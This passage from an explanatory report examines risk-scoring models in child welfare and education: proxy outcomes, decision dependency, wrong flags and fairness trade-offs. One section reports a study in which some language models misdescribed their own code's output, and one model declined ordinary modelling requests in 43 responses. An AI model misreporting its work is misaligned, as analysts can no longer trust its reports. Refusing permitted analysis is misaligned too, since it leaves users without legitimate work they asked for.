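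Hansen and colleagues call this age discrimination and advise against any use of the tool. They could not see the training data, so they could not measure how many real children it misjudged. Their evidence is still strong, because anyone can check the formula. Using age was not necessarily a mistake, but the developers based its weight on past reporting without comparing it with what is known about small children's vulnerability.

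The developers have since built a new version, which they say is not biased by gender or ethnicity. The auditors found no published evidence for that claim. By the time of the audit, legal experts had questioned whether testing the tool on real cases was lawful, and further trials were on hold.

### Oregon's corrected scores

Oregon openly tried to correct for race in its Safety at Screening Tool, which it introduced in 2018, according to PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*. The tool used more than 180 variables from the state's child welfare records, including the child's race. It predicted whether a court would remove the child within two years if the agency investigated the report, and whether the agency would investigate a later report if it screened this one out. Screeners saw each prediction as a score from 1 to 4.

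Oregon DHS made the correction in the last step, when the tool converted probabilities to scores, by setting different cut-offs for each racial group. The same probability could therefore produce a score of 3 for one child and 2 for another. The agency looked for cut-offs that made error rates more equal without losing much accuracy. The table gives the results for the removal model. Oregon DHS identifies the groups only by codes, which probably stand for Black (BL), Hispanic (HS), Native American (NV), and white or Asian (WA).

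| Group | False positives before | False positives after | False negatives before | False negatives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BL | 15% | 21% | 36% | 29% |
| HS | 19% | 21% | 29% | 27% |
| NV | 34% | 27% | 24% | 30% |
| WA | 16% | 20% | 34% | 30% |
| All | 17% | 21% | 33% | 29% |

The false positive figures are shares of the children whom courts did not remove, and the false negative figures are shares of the children whom courts removed. Oregon DHS summarised the disparities by dividing the lower error rate by the higher one for each pair of groups and taking the lowest result. A score of 1 means equal error rates. The score rose from 0.43 to 0.76, while accuracy fell only from 81% to 79%.

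The correction worked by the department's own definition, but it reduced false positives only for the NV group, whose rate had been about twice any other group's. For the BL group, the false positive rate rose by six percentage points, while the model missed fewer removals. If BL does stand for Black, a correction meant to reduce racial bias would have flagged more Black children whom courts never removed. That may be justified if it helps find more children in danger, but parents who heard only that the tool had a "fairness correction" would probably not expect it. The figures come from old records, so they don't show how screeners used the corrected scores.

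Oregon stopped using the tool at the end of June 2022, soon after the Associated Press reported on racial disparities in Allegheny County's tool. Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk Algorithm* (2022) reports that the department's spokesman, Jake Sunderland, denied any connection with the media coverage. Tech Newsday's *Oregon Scraps AI Tool Used In Child Welfare System* (2022) reports that he said the tool did not fit the state's new screening process, which used Structured Decision Making, and that the agency wanted to reduce disparities. Neither article shows whether the correction had failed.

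### What US and European law allow

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which a neutral rule can cause unintentionally. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including state child welfare agencies and most universities. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI covered both. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so enforcement depended on the government (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026, *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*).

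The government has now given up that role. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its Title VI regulations that December. The U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) removed it from that department's regulations, effective July 24, 2026. The federal health department, which funds child welfare agencies, announced a matching rule on July 23.

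The county in the worked example could therefore flag Black families three times as often as white families without breaking these federal rules, unless someone showed that it intended to discriminate. HHS, the health department, will still consider statistical disparities as part of the evidence of intent. State civil rights laws remain in force, and in *Department of Education ends disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI*, Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) expect a legal challenge to the education rule.

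Supporters of the change say the old rules pushed institutions to balance their results by race. Critics told Walsh and Sawchuk that intentional discrimination is harder to prove, and that the old rules had made schools more careful even though the government seldom enforced them. The critics' point matters for risk scores because a model can produce a large disparity without anyone intending it.

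Including race in a score or setting thresholds by race is riskier, because the institution is deliberately treating people differently by race. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools* (2026) reports that the administration has threatened to punish schools for considering race at all in their policies and practices. A university that followed Yu and colleagues' recommendation, or a state that revived Oregon's correction, could expect a challenge. Current federal policy therefore favours leaving race out, even where this produces less equal results.

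A model's errors can be compared by race without using race to score anyone. *U.S. DOJ Rescinds Disparate-Impact Rule*, by the law firm Pillsbury, notes that in July 2025 the attorney general advised recipients of federal money to evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. The firm sees a tension between that advice and the new rules. The rules don't change the disability law at issue in Allegheny County.

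European Union law still forbids both kinds of discrimination, which it calls direct and indirect. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 applies to education and social protection as well as work. It prohibits a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the institution can show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. So DUO could not defend its profile just by saying that ethnicity was not a criterion. The EU's main directive on age discrimination covers only employment, so it would not apply to the Danish tool.

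European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, so an institution may be responsible for a disparity it cannot easily measure. The investigators who studied DUO's checks, for example, had to rely on national statistics for students' origins.

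## What the score is trained to predict

Oregon's correction made error rates more equal between racial groups, but each "error" was a wrong prediction of a court's decision. Most accuracy figures for child welfare models have the same weakness, because the target outcome is usually something an agency or court did.

Saxena and colleagues describe most of the models they reviewed as predicting future maltreatment. But most maltreatment happens at home, and often nobody records it, so designers have to choose a proxy.

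### Reports, findings and removals

| Target outcome | What creates the record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New report | Someone calls the hotline | People watch some families more closely than others |
| Substantiated finding | A caseworker accepts the evidence | Caseworkers and legal definitions differ |
| Foster placement | A court orders a removal | Courts rarely see children whom nobody reports |
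| Death or near-fatal injury | A child dies or nearly dies | Too rare for fitting a model |

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) explains how the developers of the county's tool chose what it would predict. They ruled out deaths and near-deaths because the county had too few. Only 21 children had died or nearly died more than 50 days after a report, and screeners had turned away 10 of those reports. The developers also ruled out substantiated findings because the county had no very meaningful definition of substantiation for the less severe reports that screeners decide on. The first version was therefore trained to predict whether there would be a new report if screeners turned the family away, and whether the child would be placed in foster care if the county investigated.

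Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* why the tool's second version stopped predicting new reports. A child could score high simply because a custody dispute led to frequent calls about the same issue. Reporting was also the most racially disproportionate step in the county's process, so the model tended to over-represent Black children. Screeners found that high-scoring calls looked less and less like cases to investigate.

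Removal is more serious than a phone call and needs a judge's agreement, but it is still a decision about a child, and the county does not always make that clear. The county's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". In a paper on the tool, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) defines it as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal. The two differ because many children who suffer harm stay at home, and a court may remove a child who would have been safe there.

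### How an accurate model can measure the wrong thing

Suppose a county receives reports about 1,000 families in Northside and 1,000 in another neighbourhood. The same number of families in each have a child in serious danger, but caseworkers visit Northside more often and take more of its families to court.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Families with a child in serious danger | 100 | 100 |
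| Of these, court removes the child | 80 | 40 |
| Court removes a child who was not in serious danger | 40 | 10 |
| Families that lose a child | 120 (12%) | 50 (5%) |

A model that uses only the neighbourhood will estimate a risk of 12% for Northside and 5% for Southside. Both estimates are well calibrated, meaning the outcome happens as often as the score predicts. A test on next year's records would confirm them, as long as caseworkers and courts behave the same way. But the actual rate of danger is 10% in both places. If the county flags every family above 8%, it will investigate every family in Northside and miss all 100 endangered families in Southside. The extra investigations may lead to more removals in Northside, and the next version of the model will be trained on those.

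Reporting of suspected abuse differs between racial groups. *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of children in intensive care with head injuries at 18 hospitals. Doctors were twice as likely to evaluate and report minority patients for abuse as white patients, and the gap was largest where the estimated risk of abuse was low. In that low-risk group, the difference came from two hospitals.

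Some experts think such gaps reflect poverty, which is a risk factor for abuse, and not bias among doctors. Stanford Medicine (2023) notes that earlier studies had not controlled well for poverty. If poverty raises the danger to children, some of the difference in risk scores is justified, but if doctors are quicker to suspect Black parents, a model trained on their reports will reproduce that bias. Past reports cannot show how much each contributes to the gap.

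### Tests against hospital records

Allegheny County's developers acknowledged that their model might be predicting how the child welfare system responds to families instead of what happens to children. They checked the model against records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use, whatever their parents' income.

In the first test, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services found that children who had ever scored 20 were far more likely to have visited the hospital after a physical assault than children whose highest score was 1 (3.14% against 0.18%). For self-inflicted injuries, the rates were 0.65% and 0.03%. The rates for accidental falls were much closer, at 5.25% and 3.79%. A measure of danger should produce roughly this pattern. But the test used each child's highest score and counted hospital visits from before the report as well as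 after it, so an injury could have led a doctor to call the hotline, and that call could have raised the child's score.

For the second version of the tool, Vaithianathan and colleagues also looked only at visits after a report. They compared children who met the county's high-risk definition with everyone else. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means the high-risk label has no link with the visit, and a higher ratio means labelled children had higher odds of a visit.

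| Reason for the hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The developers used cancer as a placebo test. Abuse does not cause cancer in children, so a score that measures danger should not be linked to it. They found no strong link and took this as a sign that the tool was picking out only children at risk of abuse-related injuries.

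That holds for the first column, where the cancer figure could be due to chance. But among children who were not Black, the label was linked to cancer about as strongly as to injuries from abuse, and the link with cancer was statistically significant. Perhaps high-scoring children in this group were more likely to use that hospital for everything, which would explain part of the link with injuries too. Cancer is rare and the estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 1.16 to 2.43), so this result weakens the test but doesn't invalidate it.

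The link with injuries was also weaker for Black children. One possible reason is that some of them had high scores because people reported their families more readily, not because they were in more danger.

Hospital records have their own biases, because a doctor decides whether to record an injury as abuse. *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine* cites research in which Asian and Native American patients were more likely than white patients to receive a maltreatment code. Contemporary Pediatrics (2025) describes a study in which relying on abuse codes alone led to misdiagnosis in 8.5% of cases on average. Counting all injuries avoids that problem but includes ordinary accidents. Neither count is a good check on neglect, since a child left alone overnight may never see a doctor.

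A test in New Zealand used a different target outcome, substantiated maltreatment. In *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein built a model from data on children born in 2010 and used it to score those born in 2011. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics (2018), which published the study, the model identified which of 60,006 infants were most likely to be hospitalised or die by the age of three. Two of the three researchers also developed Allegheny County's tool. Even so, the tests in both countries are fair evidence that these scores contain some information about real harm, but much weaker evidence that a given score means the same danger for every group.

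### A childhood alert system in Latin America

Allegheny County's developers at least considered what each target outcome would mean. In a national childhood alert system in Latin America, the target was chosen because it was the easiest outcome to predict. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe an audit of the system by their organisation, Eticas. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never released the report. The main findings came out only in July 2026, without the country's name.

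The model uses 280 variables from seven government sources, including school and criminal records, to score 3.9 million children. Every month, local childhood offices in the pilot areas get a list of children to prioritise, with suggested alerts for those in the top 5%. Officials present the score as a child's risk of vulnerability. The auditors examined five possible target outcomes and found that the model was trained to predict entry into a protection programme that separates children from their families, because it could predict that outcome best.

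A high score means that a child resembles children whom the state has already separated from their parents. Many children suffer severe violations of their rights but never enter a programme for separated children, because it is full, a judge decides against it or the agency never hears of them. The training data gives these children the same label as children who suffered no such violations.

The system's reported AUC was high, at 0.94, but only about 3 in 1,000 children entered a separation programme, and it is easy to rank most of the others below them. At the threshold for an alert, the model identified 73% of the children who were separated. If alerts went to the 5% of all children with the highest scores, only about 4 in 100 flagged children would be separated.

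The auditors also compared predictions between groups:

- **Age:** Predicted risk rose steeply with age. The disparity ratio, which compares how often groups are predicted to be at high risk, was 0.77 for children aged 0 to 3 and 1.8 for those aged 14 to 17.
- **Citizenship:** The model rated children with national citizenship as high risk at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children. Many migrant children lack a national identification number, so the data probably under-represents them.
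- **Indigenous status:** Indigenous children had higher predicted risk than others (1.0 against 0.78), although the developers had left this attribute out.
- **Family history:** Children with a relative who had been through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction.

The model had 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children with no information about their parents, though the developers had excluded both groups from training and testing.

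Different scores do not prove that the model is wrong, because teenagers may be in more danger than toddlers in some ways, and children whose relatives needed protection may be in more danger than other children. To check whether they are, the auditors would have needed a record of harm that did not depend on the agency. Eticas had also publicly criticised the system before auditing it, and outsiders can't check the report, which is unreleased and covers an unnamed country. The finding about the target outcome is firmer than the findings about disparities because it concerns how the developers defined the model and does not require measuring hidden abuse.

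### When help hides the risk

Suppose an agency could record every case of harm perfectly. Its model could still mislead screeners because of decision dependency, which means that past decisions changed the outcomes from which the model learns. It works like this:

1. A screener decides to investigate a family.
2. The investigation leads to services, such as drug treatment, and the family's situation improves.
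3. Nobody makes another report, so the agency's records show a good outcome.
4. A model learns from many such cases that families like this one are low risk.
5. A later screener sees a low score and turns a similar family away, so that family never gets the services.

In a hypothetical county, screeners have handled 1,000 reports about parents with a recent drug relapse and 1,000 about parents who argue loudly. Treatment works well for the first group, but investigating the second makes no difference.

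| | Recent relapse | Loud arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 900 | 200 |
| Of these, new report | 90 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
| Screened out | 100 | 800 |
| Of these, new report | 50 (50%) | 160 (20%) |
| New report, all families | 140 (14%) | 200 (20%) |

A model that learns from all the records uses the last row and ranks the arguing parents as the greater risk. If screeners followed that ranking and turned away the families with a relapse, about half of those families would have a new report.

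In the usual notation, X stands for the recorded facts about a family. T is 1 if the agency investigated and 0 if it did not, and Y is 1 if a new report followed. Y(0) is what would happen without an investigation, and Y(1) is what would happen with one. E means the average, and the bar means "among families with". The screener needs to know

E[Y(0) | X]

which is the risk if she turns the family away. The usual model estimates E[Y | X] instead, a mixture that depends on what earlier screeners did:

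E[Y | X] = P(T = 1 | X) × E[Y(1) | X, T = 1] + P(T = 0 | X) × E[Y(0) | X, T = 0]

For the families with a relapse, this is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.14. The number the screener needs is 0.50.

The simplest remedy is to train the model only on untreated cases, which here are the families that screeners turned away. Under certain assumptions, this gives the right answer:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

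The first step requires conditional ignorability, which means that among families with the same recorded facts, the screeners' choice is independent of what would have happened without an investigation. The second requires consistency, which means that the recorded outcome for a family that was not investigated is its Y(0), the outcome without an investigation. Investigating one family must not change the outcome for another. The method also requires overlap, which means that for every combination of facts the model will score, screeners turned some families away.

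Ignorability is the hardest assumption to defend, and no one can test it with the records alone. Suppose a screener investigated because they heard a child screaming, but didn't record it. If this happened often, the 100 families with a relapse that screeners turned away were the safer ones, and the true risk for the whole group is above 50%. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments under Unmeasured Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Rambachan) proposes a way to put limits on how much such unrecorded facts could matter.

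The law can prevent overlap between investigated and uninvestigated cases. Allegheny County must investigate every report of abuse or severe neglect, so a model has no uninvestigated reports of this kind to learn from.

The county's developers wrote in 2017 that they would ideally have data on children for whom nobody had taken any action, but that such data is never available in child protection. In their records, 53% of the children whom screeners turned away had another report within two years, compared with 45% of those the county investigated. Foster placement was less common among the children turned away (5%) than among those investigated (13%). Neither comparison shows the effect of an investigation, because screeners had chosen which families to investigate.

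For the second version, the developers trained the model only on the 45,801 of 82,211 records in which the county had investigated. This avoids mixing investigated and uninvestigated cases, but the score then estimates the chance of removal if the county investigates, and a screener also needs to know what will happen if it doesn't. The score can still understate risk where services helped, because a family that kept its child thanks to those services counts as low-risk.

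### Two models of the same hotline

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, used more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's hotline to measure how much this matters. They built two models of the chance of a new report within six months. They trained the usual model on all the calls and the counterfactual model only on calls that screeners had turned away. Both models were random forests, which average the results of many decision trees. Coston and colleagues did not use foster placement as the target because it is observed only for cases under investigation.

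Comparing the models was difficult, because nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation. The researchers estimated it with a doubly robust method, which averages this quantity over all cases:

s₀(X) + [(1 − T) / (1 − π(X))] × (Y − s₀(X))

s₀(X) is the counterfactual model's estimate, and π(X) is the estimated chance that screeners would investigate. For a family that was investigated, the second term is zero, leaving only the estimate. For a family that was not, the second term corrects the estimate using what happened. The correction gets more weight for families that screeners would usually investigate, since few of them are in the group that was not investigated. The average is correct if either the counterfactual model or the model of screeners' choices is correct, which is why statisticians call the method doubly robust. The method still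 needs the assumptions above.

In an ordinary test against recorded outcomes, the usual model looked better than the counterfactual model. The doubly robust test reversed the result and showed that the usual model underestimated risk for both Black and white families. The ordinary test also made the counterfactual model look racially unfair. The agency had investigated Black families more often, and the services had lowered their risk, so the model seemed to overestimate their risk.

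The researchers then checked both models against later decisions by social workers. If each model flagged half of all calls, about the share the county was investigating, the usual model would flag just over half of the cases in which a child later went into foster care, and the counterfactual model would flag 73% of them. In ranking cases by the chance of placement, the usual model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the counterfactual model had an AUC of 0.62.

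An AUC of 0.62 is still poor, and this check assumes that social workers generally removed the right children. But the two checks have different weaknesses, and the same model did better on both. The study did not test the tool the county was using, which was trained to predict different outcomes.

### Asking a language model to write the code

Analysts now often use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write their code and sometimes to choose the outcome to predict. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

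Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic would deal with decision dependency. They described a set of invented hotline records, based on Allegheny County's, and asked the models for code that would predict new reports and inform future screening decisions. In the description, they mentioned that investigated families were referred for services. Each model answered seven versions of the request 30 times.

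The researchers accepted three solutions. The code could train only on untreated cases, or give those cases weights that made them representative of everyone. It could also use the screening decision as a predictor and set it to "not investigated" when scoring new families. These are the child welfare results for six of the versions:

| What the request added | Six models tested in August | Five newer models tested in September |
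|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 23% |
| How the score will be used, and that investigation may protect children | 51% | 100% |
| The same, with "high risk" defined as risk if screened out | 68% | 100% |
| The formula for the target and the ignorability assumption | 93% | 100% |
| An instruction to train only on untreated cases, with the reason | 99% | 100% |
| The formula, the assumption and the instruction | 99% | 100% |

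The newer models gave 34 correct answers without guidance. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 24 of them, Claude Fable 5.1 gave 7, and the other three models gave the remaining 3 in 90 attempts.

Without guidance, 86 of the newer models' 150 responses explained that services affect the recorded outcomes, but still provided code that trained on those outcomes. Of these, 63 included a warning that the code did not estimate what the risk would be without an investigation. An analyst who ran the code without reading the explanation would miss the warning. Some of the August models' responses were worse because they incorrectly described the code as predicting risk for screened-out families.

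Even when the models wrote good code, they usually did not state the assumptions behind it. When told to train only on untreated cases, the newer models named at least one assumption in 36% of their responses, compared with 4% for the earlier models. The earlier models declined to predict outcomes for individual children in 44 responses, 43 of them from GPT-5.6 Sol, because of concerns about ranking families.

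The shortest request was not an entirely fair test, because it told the models to predict new reports and they did. A language model graded the answers, and nobody ran the code. In the main check of the code, the grader agreed with a human on 104 of 105 responses from the newer models. Without guidance, the newer models solved a similar problem about job training 78% of the time, but one about healthcare only 2% of the time. The researchers suspect that the job training data was familiar to the models, because statisticians have used it for decades to study this same issue.

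Encouragingly, a few plain sentences about how screening affects families were enough for the newer models, but somebody has to know to write them. Even perfectly correct code would not fix the proxy, because the score would still predict phone calls to a hotline.

### Grades, retention and graduation

Universities can choose better outcomes to predict, because grades and degrees matter to students in themselves. But neither covers everything students would call success.

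| Target outcome | When the university knows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Course grade | End of term | How strictly the lecturer marked, and whether the student will remember any of it |
| Retention | Usually the next year | Why a student left or stayed |
| Graduation | Several years later | Whether the degree was any use, and what students gained who left without one |

Whether a model predicts grades or retention can change who gets help. A student with excellent marks who plans to transfer to a better university is low risk in a grade model but high risk in a retention model. A student who barely passes every course may get the opposite scores. Retention also matches the university's interest in tuition income more closely than the student's interests, because a student who stays in the wrong programme for another year counts as a success.

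Graduation is usually closer than grades to what the student came for. But to predict it, a university has to train the model on people who enrolled years ago, when courses, fees and support may have been different. Grades are available soon enough to help a student in the same term. An early alert system could reasonably use them to decide whom to contact, as long as the university also checks whether more of the students it contacts graduate.

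Decision dependency affects all three outcomes. Coston and colleagues give the example of a school where everyone who gets tutoring passes the exam, but only boys attend because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to flag too many boys, because some of the boys it flagged were tutored and passed. If the school adjusted the model to remove these apparent errors, it would lower boys' risk scores and might deny tutoring to boys who need it.

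Universities can deal with this more easily than child welfare agencies can. If 100 students would benefit from tutoring but there are only 50 places, a university can assign the places at random and compare the two groups afterwards. Random assignment makes the ignorability assumption hold by design. An agency cannot ignore reports of child abuse at random, so it has to rely on old records and argue that screeners wrote down everything that mattered.

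## Wrong flags and who receives them

Even a model trained on good data to predict the right outcome will flag some people wrongly. The number of wrong flags depends on both how good the model is and how common the outcome is. When the outcome is rare, most flags can be wrong even if the model's error rates look low.

### Ten thousand children

Suppose an agency scores 10,000 children, 2% of whom will be seriously injured within two years. Its model has a false negative rate of 20%, so it misses a fifth of the children who will be injured. Its false positive rate is 10%, so it flags a tenth of the children who won't be.

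| | Will be injured | Will not be injured | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 flags, 980 (86%) are wrong. The model is still informative, since a flagged child is seven times as likely to be injured as the average child (14% against 2%). It flags four fifths of the children who are injured and only a tenth of those who are not, but the second group is so much larger that it accounts for most of the flags.

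If 20% of the children were going to be injured, the same error rates would give 1,600 right flags and 800 wrong ones, so only a third of the flags would be wrong. With an injury rate of 2%, the agency would have to cut the false positive rate to about 1.6%, without missing any more children, for half the flags to be right. It could not do this just by raising the threshold.

People sometimes use "false positive rate" for the 86%, the share of flags that are wrong, but the standard meaning is the 10%.

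### The AURA test in Los Angeles

A test in Los Angeles County that ended in October 2014 produced about 22 wrong flags for every correct one. It used AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment), a model that the software company SAS had built to find children who would die or suffer severe harm. *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* (Nash, 2017), a report from the county's Office of Child Protection, reports 171 correct flags and 3,829 wrong ones.

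Commentators drew opposite conclusions from the Los Angeles County test. Chronicle of Social Change's *Supervisors Are Right to Push L.A. County on Replacing SDM*, an opinion column, calls it a spectacular success because flagging the top 10% of scores would have caught 76% of the deaths and severe injuries. NCCPR's *Los Angeles County quietly drops its first child welfare predictive analytics experiment* (2017) mocks a "95 percent false positive rate", but that figure is the share of flags that were wrong.

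Both describe the same 171 cases. If the 4,000 flags were the top tenth, there were about 40,000 referrals and 225 deaths or severe injuries, a rate of about 0.6%. The false positive rate in the usual sense was then just under 10%, almost the same as in the invented example. Flagging a tenth of the referrals at random would have caught about 22 of the 225, so AURA had found a real pattern, but it was a poor basis for sending out investigators. Nash feared that so many wrong flags would overwhelm the agency and objected that SAS kept the model's workings secret. The county dropped AURA.

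The manual checklist the county kept also missed many children. Nash reports that among children who later died, 142 were rated high or very high risk and 112 were rated low or moderate.

The county now has a different model, which it introduced in 2021. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Of the children the model would have placed in the top tenth, 56.9% entered foster care within two years, compared with 8% of the others. So about 43% of the top flags would have been wrong, down from 96% with AURA.

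Much of this improvement comes from predicting a different outcome. Roughly 13% of the investigated children were later placed in foster care, making placement more than 20 times as common as the incidents AURA was designed to predict. The county gets fewer wrong flags by predicting a court's decision, so its model has all the problems of that proxy. The top tenth also contained only 40.8% of the children who were later placed. The model's AUC of 0.83 measures only how well it ranks children. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues wrongly describe it as meaning that the model classified 83% of cases correctly.

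### Illinois and the 100% scores

Child welfare staff in Illinois saw risk scores that looked like probabilities but weren't. The state's Department of Children and Family Services used a program called Rapid Safety Feedback, from the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and the company Mindshare Technology, to score children from 1 to 100 after a report of abuse. Miller (2017), in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*, quotes the Chicago Tribune's finding that the program gave more than 4,100 children a 90% or greater "probability" of death or serious injury within two years, and gave 369 children under nine a "probability" of 100%.

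If those figures had been correct, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would have been killed or badly hurt. Eckerd Connects replied that a score showed how closely a child matched past cases, and that the wording on the state's portal was confusing. It added that 4,100 was less than 3% of the 150,000 or more cases it had analysed over two years. That is a much smaller share than AURA flagged, but a caseworker with a long list of children at 90% or more cannot tell how urgent any of them is.

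The program also missed children who died. Semaj Crosby died in April 2017 at 17 months old, after at least ten investigations by the department. She did not have a high score. In December the department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 program because it "didn't seem to be predicting much", according to the Associated Press (2017). The Tribune had found data entry errors in two of the cases the program missed, and investigations of siblings that the program had failed to link. Eckerd blamed the state's data.

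To establish a false negative rate, someone would have to count all the deaths and severe injuries among children with high and low scores, not just a few deaths. Neither Walker's nor Eckerd's statements included such a count. Eckerd said at the time that seven other states were using versions of the program.

### A trial in four English councils

The research centre What Works for Children's Social Care published a more careful test in September 2020, summarised in *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021). Four English councils each chose two outcomes that mattered to their social workers, such as whether a child whose case was closed would return within a year and then need a protection plan. The researchers trained models on three to seven years of each council's records and tested them on unseen cases. They compared four designs to see whether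 text from social workers' reports helped, and whether a model trained only on earlier cases could predict later ones.

The researchers set the pass mark, an average precision of 0.65, before they started. Precision is the share of flags that are right, which was 14% in the example of 10,000 children. To get the average, researchers lower the threshold step by step, record the precision each time the model correctly flags another child at risk, and take the mean. A perfect ranking scores 1. Random guessing scores about the same as the outcome rate, which here was 2% to 7% for seven of the eight outcomes and 17% for the other.

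None of the 24 models passed. Ten had an AUC above 0.65, but Clayton and colleagues say this is easy to achieve when so few children have the outcome. Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds* reports that, on average, the models missed four out of five children at risk and six in ten of their flags were wrong. If a council applied a model with those averages to 10,000 children, 500 of whom were at risk, the model would flag 250 children, 100 of them correctly, and miss the other 400 who were at risk.

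Text from the reports improved some models and made others worse. Michael Sanders, who led the centre, thought staff turnover and changes in practice made the text unreliable for predicting later cases. He said anyone who claims these tools work should now publish their results.

The trial is good evidence that these councils should not have relied on such models, especially to decide that a child was safe. But the summary's warning that predictions may be no better than guessing is too strong. In the example above, 40% of flags are right when only 5% of children are at risk, which is eight times the rate expected by chance. A pass mark of 0.65 is very hard to reach with an outcome that rare, but the researchers considered even that mark too low for a model in real use, because a council has to act on individual flags.

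Later work on other outcomes has been slightly more encouraging. *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* (2025) reports promising results and recommends linking several sets of records, but its tests also showed potential biases.

### Three kinds of equal treatment

Overall error rates don't show whether the wrong flags fall mainly on one group. Researchers can check this in several ways, and most of the arguments are about three of them.

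Calibration compares people with the same score. If 30% of white families with a score of 0.30 later lose a child to foster care, then 30% of Black families with that score should too. Equal false positive rates require the model to flag the same share of the people in each group who would not have the outcome. Equal false negative rates require it to miss the same share of the people in each group who do have the outcome.

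A model usually can't meet all three standards, even though each sounds like a minimum. Suppose the outcome is twice as common in group B as in group A, and a model gives everyone a score of either 60% or 10%. The institution flags everyone with a score of 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have the outcome | 200 (20%) | 400 (40%) |
| Score of 60%, flagged | 200 | 600 |
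| Of these, have the outcome | 120 (60%) | 360 (60%) |
| Score of 10%, not flagged | 800 | 400 |
| Of these, have the outcome | 80 (10%) | 40 (10%) |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800 (10%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| False negative rate | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet people who would never have had the outcome are four times as likely to be flagged if they are in group B. People who do have the outcome are four times as likely to be missed if they are in group A.

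Now suppose the designers give group B the same error rates as group A. They flag 240 of the 400 people in group B with the outcome and 60 of the 600 without it. The same label then no longer carries the same risk in both groups. A flag is right 80% of the time in group B and 60% in group A. Among people without a flag, 23% in group B have the outcome, compared with 10% in group A.

No cleverer model can escape this, because the quantities are tied together by arithmetic. Let p be a group's outcome rate and v the share of its flags that are right. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people, the number of right flags is N × p × (1 − FNR). For every right flag there are (1 − v) / v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

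FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.10 for group A and 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.9 = 0.40 for group B. If two groups have the same v and the same FNR but different outcome rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the flags are never wrong.

The best-known dispute over wrong flags is about a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Nash quotes ProPublica's finding that the tool labelled 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk. These figures show that Black defendants were wrongly labelled higher risk more often, but the gap alone doesn't prove that the score was miscalibrated, because a calibrated score can produce this pattern whenever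 recorded reoffending differs between groups.

The arithmetic also uses the recorded outcome rates as they stand, even where part of the difference in rates comes from how caseworkers and courts behave, as in the Northside example.

### When a flag brings an investigation, and when it brings help

Which measure matters most depends on what happens to the people flagged. Suppose the groups in the table are families, and an investigator visits every flagged family. Group B has the stronger complaint, because 40% of its safe families face a needless investigation, compared with 10% in group A. An agency that uses flags this way should look first at false positive rates.

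If the groups are students and each flagged student is offered a tutor, group A has more reason to complain. The university would miss 40% of the group A students who are going to fail, compared with 10% in group B. The extra flags in group B do those students little harm, so false negative rates matter more than false positive rates.

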